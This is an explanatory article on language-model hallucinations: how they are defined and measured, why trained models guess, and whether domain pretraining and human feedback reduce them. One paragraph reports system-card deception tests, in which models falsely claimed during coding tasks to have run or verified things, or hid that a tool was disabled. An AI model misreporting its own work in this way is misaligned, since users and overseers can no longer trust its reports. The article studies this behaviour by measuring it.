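# Reducing hallucinations in deployed language models with domain-specific data and human feedback

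## What counts as a hallucination, and how the rate is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words come next. Lawyers use such models to find precedents and draft briefs, doctors use them to summarise records, and companies use them to deal with customers. The text is fluent whether or not it is correct. A model sometimes names a court case that never took place, or summarises a patient's record and includes a finding that isn't there. Researchers call this hallucination, a term they were already using for machine translation in the 2000s. The term remains common despite critics such as the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who objects that it treats software as a person and passes off plain errors as quirks.

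A hallucination is output that states as fact something that is false or that the documents supplied to the model do not support. It is also a fabrication when the thing it names does not exist, such as an invented judgment or test result. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained fabricated academic sources and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Air Canada's support chatbot, by contrast, gave the wrong terms for a real discount. It stated that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after booking. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages in 2024. Anyone can quickly expose an invented source by searching a library catalogue, but a customer had to find and read the airline's policy to catch the chatbot's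 error.

Developers try to reduce hallucinations by training models on a profession's texts and human reviewers' judgements, and they usually report success as a fall in some percentage. To interpret that percentage, readers need to know which errors the testers counted and what total they divided by.

### Truth about the world and support in the documents

The definition of hallucination includes two standards, and an answer can meet one while failing the other. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, calls them factuality, which is agreement with the real world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the text the model received. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a failure of faithfulness with a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the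 regulator approved it in 2019. Its example of pure invention is the sentence "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885." A reader can catch the vaccine error by checking the article alone, but needs outside knowledge to establish that the tiger never existed.

Text can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a nurse typed a penicillin allergy into the wrong patient's chart, a summary that repeats the allergy would match the chart but be wrong about the patient. Someone testing the model as a summariser would not count this as an error, but someone checking whether the patient can safely have penicillin would.

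Much of the literature also uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but inconsistently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, defines an extrinsic hallucination as added content that cannot be verified against the source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses "extrinsic" for a model's errors about facts that its training text covered. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the source is therefore extrinsic under the survey's definition, but not necessarily under the other. The survey also counts any violation of the user's instructions as a failure of faithfulness, so a summary twice the requested length is a hallucination. That definition seems too broad to be useful to anyone checking facts.

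*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) measures, and sorts existing benchmarks by the definition each one uses. RAGTruth contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with hallucinated words marked, so it measures whether the documents support the answers. *HalluLens* (2025) has three tests that don't supply a document: short questions drawn from Wikipedia, questions that call for longer answers, and questions about things that do not exist, which the model should decline to answer. A model could do well on RAGTruth and still give a long description of something that does not exist, such as the Parisian Tiger.

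### Errors that resemble hallucinations

An outdated answer was correct when the model's training text was written but became false when something such as a law or dosage guideline changed. A test of truth counts it as an error unless the testers exclude such questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) excludes them by admitting only facts that never change, such as a country's capital, or questions that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995. *The Map of Misbelief* likewise excludes events after the end of the training data. This separation makes sense for research, because newer documents will correct an outdated answer but will not necessarily stop a model from inventing one. It suits lawyers less well, because an overruled precedent presented as good law does the same damage whether the model's information was outdated or the model invented the claim.

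A discharge summary that fails to mention an allergy may contain no false statements, so checking for hallucinations won't catch the omission. Because a shorter summary makes fewer statements, a model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving more out, and a hospital that tracks only hallucinations will see this as an improvement.

In a reasoning error, the model draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts. For example, it may correctly read the date of an injury and the length of the limitation period from the file, then miscalculate the deadline for filing suit. A test that checks only final answers will count the wrong deadline as a hallucination, although the remedy, such as a calculator or a check of the working, has little to do with the model's factual knowledge.

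Deliberate falsehood is harder to separate from hallucination because it depends on intention, which nobody can determine from a model's output. Researchers instead look for cases in which the record of a session contradicts the model's account of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, separates its tests of "deception" from its hallucination test. One deception test counts false reports during coding tasks, such as a claim that the model completed an action or verified a result when it did not. Another disables the search tool, gives the model a task that normally needs a web search, and counts the final messages that don't disclose the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed the search test ten times as often. These tests measure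 misrepresentation but don't establish its cause, since a false "I ran the tests" could come from something like a lie or from the same guesswork that generates an invented citation.

### Three hard cases

A brief that cites a real judgment for a rule the court never laid down contains a hallucination, because the statement about what the judgment holds is false even though the judgment itself is not fabricated. If the software had given the model the judgment's text, the statement is also unsupported by that text. A program that only looks up citations in a database will miss this error, so a count of invented cases gives only a lower limit on the errors in a brief. No definition can fully separate strained readings from false ones, because the difference is a matter of degree and lawyers often disagree about what cases hold.

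A model can support a correct statement with an invented source. For example, it might write that metformin, a diabetes drug, can upset the stomach, which is true, but cite a journal article that does not exist. Someone scoring whole answers would record one answer with a hallucination, while someone scoring individual claims would record one right and one wrong. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, uses a stricter definition. It counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, on the grounds that the model's reasoning failed even though the result was true. This definition is reasonable, but hardly anyone outside the developer could apply it because it requires searching the training data.

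The last case is a true detail absent from the note. A doctor asks for a summary of an admission note about pneumonia, and the summary adds that the patient has type 2 diabetes. She does have it, but the note doesn't mention it, so the addition is an error only if the summary is judged by support rather than truth. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that whether such an addition counts as a hallucination can depend on the task and the expected scope of the output, which seems right. A doctor who had supplied the patient's other records and wanted everything known about her would have no complaint. For a summary of one note, it is better to count the addition as a hallucination. The model could not have taken the diabetes from the note, so it was right by luck, and the same behaviour will add diabetes to the summaries of patients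 who do not have it.

### From raw text to a working tool

The first and by far the largest stage of making a language model is pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts the next word at every point, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text provides only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

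Continued pretraining resumes the same training on a large body of text from one field, such as court judgments, clinical notes or company filings. This changes what text the model has seen, but still includes no examples of questions with good answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, experts write or select example prompts together with the answers they want, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those answers. A few thousand such pairs may teach the model the form of a legal memorandum or a radiology report, and the habit of answering a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

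In human feedback training, people compare two outputs, rate one, or correct it, rather than having to write the perfect answer themselves. The developer often uses these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer, and then adjusts the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Either way, training can only pass on what the reviewers noticed, so if they did not check a citation, their approval is little evidence that the cited case exists.

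Retrieval happens later, when somebody uses the finished tool. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. This doesn't change the model, but it lets a tester check whether the passages support the answer, as well as whether the answer is true. Retrieval still depends on what the model learned in training. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement for a factual test by a company that compares AI models, gives the example of a question about "MCP" that clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that lacks this knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

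### What to divide by

When a question has one right answer, a model can be right, be wrong, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. For example, two models might be given the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 300 wrong. Model B answers 600, gets 40 of those wrong, and abstains on the other 400.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
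| Accuracy: right answers out of all questions | 70% | 56% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 30% | 4% |
| Wrong answers out of attempted questions | 30% | 6.7% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 9.1% |
| SimpleQA's combined score | 70% | 70% |

Model A is clearly more accurate, but it also has a far higher rate of wrong answers, and the size of that gap depends on whether the rate is per question or per attempt. A manager can use the rate per question to estimate how many wrong answers users will receive, though a model that always abstained would score perfectly on it and be useless. The rate per attempt is closer to what an individual user wants to know, which is how far to trust an answer the model gives.

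The fourth row follows the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the test just mentioned. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. In effect, this measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. It does not measure how often users encounter errors. A model that answered 999 of 1,000 questions correctly and one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

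The last row uses the single score from SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. As *HalluLens* describes it, graders sort the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The score is the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those attempted, an average that stays near the lower of the two. Surprisingly, models A and B score exactly the same, though one gave more than seven times as many wrong answers as the other.

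Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2025 that on SimpleQA, its model o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but it made almost two thirds fewer errors. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the error rate fell less, from about 76% to 54%, so the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered. Leaderboards that rank by accuracy would put o4-mini first, which is one reason models guess.

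How well a model chooses when to abstain depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Model B got 560 of its 600 attempts right. If it had known no more than model A and had picked its 400 abstentions at random, it would have got about 420 right and 180 wrong.

### Long answers, one claim at a time

Most professional documents are longer than a quiz answer, and a page of text is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, became the standard method for scoring such text. A program splits each biography into short statements of one fact each, such as a birthplace or the year of a prize. A person or another model then checks whether Wikipedia supports each statement, and the score is the share of statements it supports. A true statement that is missing from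 Wikipedia therefore counts against the model, because the method checks only for support there.

Rates per claim are generally much lower than rates per answer. If 100 reports contain 20 claims each and 5% of the claims are false, there are 100 false claims. About 64 of the reports will contain at least one if the false claims fall at random, but the number could range from five, if they are all clustered together, to 100, if they are spread evenly. A lawyer who has to sign the whole document cares about the share of faulty reports, which can't be calculated from the 5% rate alone.

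Padding also distorts the rate per claim. A model that adds eighteen safe, obvious claims to two doubtful ones has a lower rate than a model that makes only the two doubtful claims, but the reader is no better off. The method doesn't count omissions either.

A model's measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on the test set-up. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 models with web browsing on FActScore and LongFact, which both test long answers, and found average hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7%. One of the five, o4-mini, had answered 75% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly. The long-answer tests covered easier topics, allowed web access and used a different denominator, but both results were reported as hallucination rates for o4-mini.

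### The errors of automatic judges

Most developers can't afford to have people grade tens of thousands of answers, so they use another language model as the judge and give it either a reference answer or a source document to compare with. Mistakes can come from the judge or from the material it is given.

A benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed OpenAI's SimpleQA and found noisy and incorrect labels, unbalanced topics and redundant questions. They removed duplicates, rebalanced the topics, reconciled conflicting sources and cut the set to 1,000 prompts. They also rewrote the instructions for the automatic grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on the cleaned set, a combined score of 55.6. Haas and colleagues work at Google, which also makes Gemini. This is no reason to doubt their corrections, but it makes publishing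 the questions and evaluation code more useful, because others can check the work.

The judge may also misread an answer. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 2% of right ones. If a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, the judge will flag 36 of the wrong answers and about 19 correct ones. It will report a rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 4%, and more than a third of the answers it flags will be correct. If 300 answers are wrong, the same judge will report about 28% instead of 30%. Such a judge overstates low hallucination rates and understates high ones, and as models improve, correct answers make up a growing share of those it flags. When two models score 3% and 4%, the difference may be no larger than the judge's own error.

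One response is to use several judges. Artificial Analysis used to grade its test of legal work with a single model. The newer version uses a panel of three and checks every piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### General models in late 2026

The AA-Omniscience test provides the most recent independent figures on recall. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate described above, the test gives a net score from −100 to 100. Right answers add to the score, wrong answers subtract from it, and abstentions do neither.

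Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on it, at 54, followed by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.1 would be right on 68% of the questions and wrong on about 22%, and its hallucination rate as the test calculates it would be close to 70%. Carbon would be right on about 59%, wrong on about 5%, and without a full answer on the rest. The two closely resemble models A and B. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so its accuracy cannot be much above 48%, and its hallucination rate is only 4% because it declines to answer most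 of the questions it cannot get right.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that hardly ever guesses, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A buyer who sorted the table by hallucination rate would find it at the top, even though it would be a poor source of facts.

The best net score on that earlier version nonetheless rose from 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus when the test appeared in November 2025, to 44 for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later. Only three models scored above zero at launch. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the accompanying paper by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. This means they answered roughly 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly. Scores on version 1.1 are not comparable with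 these, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, which by itself lowered most models' scores. The company also compared public with private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so models do not seem to benefit from having seen the public ones in training.

The best-known ranking of how closely models stick to a supplied text comes from the company Vectara, which has models summarise short documents and counts the summaries that contain information missing from the original. It tracks refusals separately. In August 2025, according to TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*, OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate of 0.8% and xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 4.8%. By July 2026, *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026), an article by the consultancy AlixPartners, put the best models at 3% to 14% on Vectara's test. Both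 accounts are second-hand. The higher rates would be evidence that models had become worse only if Vectara had used the same documents and the same judge in both years, which neither article establishes.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably do not measure general factual accuracy. The page lists the benchmark under alignment, and the hallucination test it describes concerns false claims by the model about its own capabilities. The threefold improvement reported for that test is consistent with the two percentages. The Astra figure also changed on launch day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the page and found that it read 4.2%, then 2%, and later 4.2% again.

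The system card also describes a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, removed identifying details, and ran the new models on them. It then checked whether each response contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at the settings where the model reasons least before answering. OpenAI warns against treating the results as error rates for everyday use, because the test used only conversations in which a model had already made an error.

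## Why trained models guess

In the tests above, models often gave a wrong answer when they could have abstained. The most developed explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining would produce a model that makes false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. They also argue that later training does not correct this because the tests on which developers compete give no credit for "I don't know".

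Their first example is Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

The argument starts by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and telling valid statements from errors. In the second task, half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. If the probability is above a threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The authors set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors and prove that, for any model trained on true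 statements,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies in the "Is it valid?" task. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a narrow sense, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

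The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. The classifier accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Since the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification task, the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the task. The classifier rejects a true statement only if the model gives it a very low probability, at or below the same 1/|E| threshold. Suppose these rejected truths make up 20% of the training text, and therefore 10% of the task. A well-calibrated model will also put about 20% of its output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output is false, because the true statements below the threshold are few and each is improbable.

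The inequality allows a model to be free of errors, but not if the model is also well calibrated and unable to tell truth from falsehood. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, works through the case of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. This model never makes an error, but it puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the inequality holds. A model that only recites sentences from its training text also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to the true sentences it hasn't seen, so δ grows by the share of text those sentences account for.

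Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its fit to the training text. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 are consistent with this. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that adjusts a model to earn higher scores.

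Later training can make δ large, and the minimum guaranteed by the inequality may then fall to zero. The proof explains why a pretrained model makes false statements, but a developer can't use it to calculate the hallucination rate of a finished chatbot.

Misclassification can occur even when no facts are missing. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Training DeepSeek-V3 on more text about the company would not have helped it count the letters.

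### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so thousands of known birthdays don't help it predict another person's. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many texts give it, but for most people the only source may be an obituary.

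The paper measures this with the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. A model could memorise these facts, but they are counted to estimate the facts that do not appear in the data. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of a sample that had appeared only once. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. The model cannot tell the right date for these people from the other 364, so if it names dates as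 often as the training text does, it will nearly always be wrong about them.

The paper shows that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate on such facts is at least the singleton rate minus three corrections. The first is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, the second shrinks as the training data grows, and the third is δ, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. For 100 million birthday statements with a singleton rate of 20%, the first two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. This lower limit is close to the best such a model can do, because a calibrated method that memorises every date in the data and guesses the rest would have an error rate of at most 20.1%. With only 1,000 statements, the second correction would exceed 100% and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

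This result assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is often untrue of professional knowledge. A model that has never encountered a particular drug may still infer from the ending "-pril" that it lowers blood pressure. The assumption fits details such as a judgment's volume and page number or a patient's potassium level much better, and lawyers and doctors need these to be exact. The theorem also gives an average that weights each question by how often the training text covers it, so someone who asks mainly about obscure cases should expect more errors than the average.

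### What a wrong answer costs

After pretraining, developers could train a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but OpenAI argues that models keep guessing because of how most tests are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing can never lower the score. A model that guesses a random date when asked for someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. OpenAI reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and software repair, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and the grading instructions may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

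The proposed remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Let t be the confidence below which a model should abstain. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability c can expect to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − t(1 − c), which simplifies to c − t. The model should therefore answer when c is greater than t and abstain when c is lower. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

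| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

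Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In the previous section's hypothetical example, model A gave 300 wrong answers and model B gave 40. Under ordinary marking, which has no penalty, A leads by 700 points to 560. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, B leads by 520 to 400. With a penalty of 9 points, B has 200 and A has −2,000.

This premise is weak because the paper proves which policy earns the highest score but doesn't measure how far developers train their models to follow it. A developer can evidently resist the incentive to guess by accepting a slightly lower accuracy score, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

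There is some evidence that models respond to stated scoring rules. Horokh and Rizzo report an experiment by Kalai and his co-authors on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often when the instructions explained that abstaining would earn partial credit. The researchers then tried asking each question twice and abstaining whenever the two answers disagreed. This reduced both hallucinations and accuracy, and it improved the net score only when the instructions included the scoring rules. The researchers were testing a remedy they had proposed themselves, and they tested it on short factual questions.

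A threshold also depends on how accurately the model estimates its own confidence. If a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, it will keep answering when it should abstain. The right value of t depends on the use. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a wrong birthday may do no harm in conversation but could be harmful in a hospital that uses it to verify a patient's treatment. The OpenAI paper accepts that penalties can't reflect the harm in every setting, and argues for stating some threshold openly even if its value is arbitrary.

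### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model has to hallucinate on arbitrary facts, regardless of its architecture or the quality of its training data. Their proof did not include questions or the response "I don't know". In the 2025 paper, they and their coauthors added both and concluded that hallucination is inevitable only for the base model that pretraining produces.

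"Why Language Models Hallucinate," a paper from OpenAI, gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, could answer those questions and do arithmetic. If it replied "I don't know" to everything else, it would never hallucinate. In a talk about the paper, coauthor Santosh Vempala went further, claiming that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

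Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, start from a different definition and reach the opposite conclusion. They treat the truth as a function that gives the correct output for every input, and count any disagreement with it as a hallucination. No program can learn every computable function, so each model must be wrong somewhere. Arguments of this type work by listing all possible models and constructing a function that differs from the first model on one input, from the second on another, and so on. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

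The theorem is consistent with the calculator example because Xu and colleagues show that no model can give the right output for everything, which is a much more demanding standard than never stating a falsehood. Under their definition, an abstention would apparently also count as a disagreement unless the function allowed it. The proof constructs that function to make the models fail, and it need not resemble anything a lawyer or doctor would ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. Even if a model fails on infinitely many inputs, users may almost never type them.

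Other versions rest on the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which also offers its own impossibility theorem, describes one argument that reduces detecting hallucinations to this problem. It interprets the result as a limit on exhaustive fact-checking in real time. Such a limit would rule out a perfect detector, but a model could still abstain whenever a check was inconclusive.

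The harder problem for a deployed tool is how much usefulness it must give up to be reliable. The calculator program is reliable because it does very little. The OpenAI paper cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Looking things up makes this trade-off less severe, because a model that finds the right document can answer from it instead of guessing or abstaining. But when the search finds nothing useful, ordinary marking still rewards a guess.

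### Errors on facts the model can recall

The singleton argument concerns facts that the model lacks. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models also fail when they have the relevant facts. They took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and wrote a description that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one out. The model had to choose which of the two named scientists matched the description, without web access. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model could recall that fact.

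Across 2,925 descriptions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low reasoning setting was wrong on 23.9%. In about 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. That share ranged from 36% to 80% across the eight combinations of model and setting, and no combination had answered both questions wrong in more than 5.5% of its errors. Knowledge still mattered, since Claude's error rate was 19% when it had both facts and 40% when it lacked at least one. When Hu and colleagues supplied both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations made no errors and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

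The researchers attribute the failures to strong associations from pretraining that override the deciding fact. In their example, a model asked to choose between Einstein and Fermi is told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, but picks Einstein because text about relativity so often names him. This explanation is less certain than the error counts. The researchers could not inspect the models' training data, and the simplest version of the idea, that models tend to choose the more famous name, was wrong. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. A model could also have answered some of the separate questions correctly by luck, which would inflate the share of errors on "known" facts.

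A second test used 500 everyday choices of the kind where someone must decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and walking would leave the car behind. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. These mistakes are closer to reasoning errors than to hallucinations as defined here, because the question contains everything the model needs. Comparisons with Gemini in the scientist test are also doubtful, because Gemini helped write that test.

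This does not refute Kalai and his co-authors. Both tests offered two options, so they did not measure whether a model would abstain, and Hu and colleagues exclude invention caused by missing knowledge from their conclusions. But the results of Hu and colleagues complicate the remedy. They tried to detect the scientist errors of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from signs of uncertainty such as disagreement between repeated answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58, while checking the answers against both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

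### Predictions for domain data and feedback

If missing facts cause errors, continued pretraining on court judgments should reduce wrong answers about those judgments, especially the ones that many later cases discuss. Retrieval has to supply information that didn't exist during training, such as a judgment delivered next month or a blood test from this morning.

Domain data could also encourage the errors it is meant to prevent. In a collection of clinical notes, most test results belong to one patient on one day, so the singleton rate is high. A calibrated model trained on the notes would learn where a potassium level belongs in a record, and would write a plausible number for a patient it has never encountered. More notes of the same kind would improve the model's style but would not supply that patient's actual result. Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model carries a similar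 risk.

Human feedback can change when the model answers, even if it adds no facts. If the reward for a right answer is 1 and the penalty for a wrong one is 3, the best policy is to abstain below 75% confidence. Training should then make model A behave more like model B, though it may give fewer right answers. Reviewers who prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know" will instead train the model to guess. Feedback on abstention should also help less with errors like those in the scientist test, where the model often shows little sign of doubt. Reviewers would need the source documents to correct those errors.

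## Training on a field's own texts

Evidence is mixed on whether continued pretraining on a field's texts reduces hallucinations. It should help if models hallucinate partly because they lack facts that those texts contain. Most studies measure accuracy on exam questions, which reveals little about how often a model invents things when it writes freely.

### Choosing and cleaning the text

The developer first needs a large body of text from the field. Court judgments and many medical articles are public, but patients' notes are confidential, so developers have trained most medical models on research papers. In languages other than English, even public material is scarce, and developers may have to extract it from the open web.

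Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, built a German medical training corpus from the German part of FineWeb2, a collection of 428 million web documents. Running a large model over all of them would have cost too much, so they had Mixtral 8x7B sort a sample of about 260,000 into good medical texts and everything else. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate Mixtral's labels, ran it on the whole collection, and kept documents that it scored at least 0.9 for "medical". In a test at that threshold, 95% of the documents the classifier kept had Mixtral's medical label, and it kept 80% of all documents with that label. The finished corpus has 7.3 million documents and 5.1 billion words.

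A filter of this kind detects text that looks medical and scientific, without checking whether it is true. When three people reviewed 100 of Mixtral's decisions, the pages it had wrongly approved included one on the health benefits of tiger nuts that linked to a curry recipe, and one about personality tests. Doll and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus inherits whatever misinformation FineWeb2 contains. The model will learn a wrong drug dose from a web page as readily as the right one.

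### Predicting the next word

Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces the average loss,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens in the text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.3. After each batch of text, the software slightly changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower L.

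This formula gives every token equal weight, which is a drawback when the goal is to prevent fabricated citations. Suppose a 1,000-token passage includes a five-token citation, and the model gives each of those five tokens a probability of 10% instead of 90%. The passage's average loss rises by only 0.011. The model can lower its loss far more by learning how judges phrase things, because phrasing makes up the rest of the passage.

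Doll and colleagues trained three models on two passes through their corpus, between 19 and 25 billion tokens depending on how each model splits German text. Training Qwen2.5 7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, took 64 hours on 64 graphics processors.

### Forgetting, and how developers limit it

Training on one field can overwrite what a model learned about others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual precaution is to mix some general text into the corpus. The developers of the legal model SaulLM-7B added a small proportion for this purpose, according to *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the German study. The right proportion is a compromise, because training on more general text leaves less training for the field itself.

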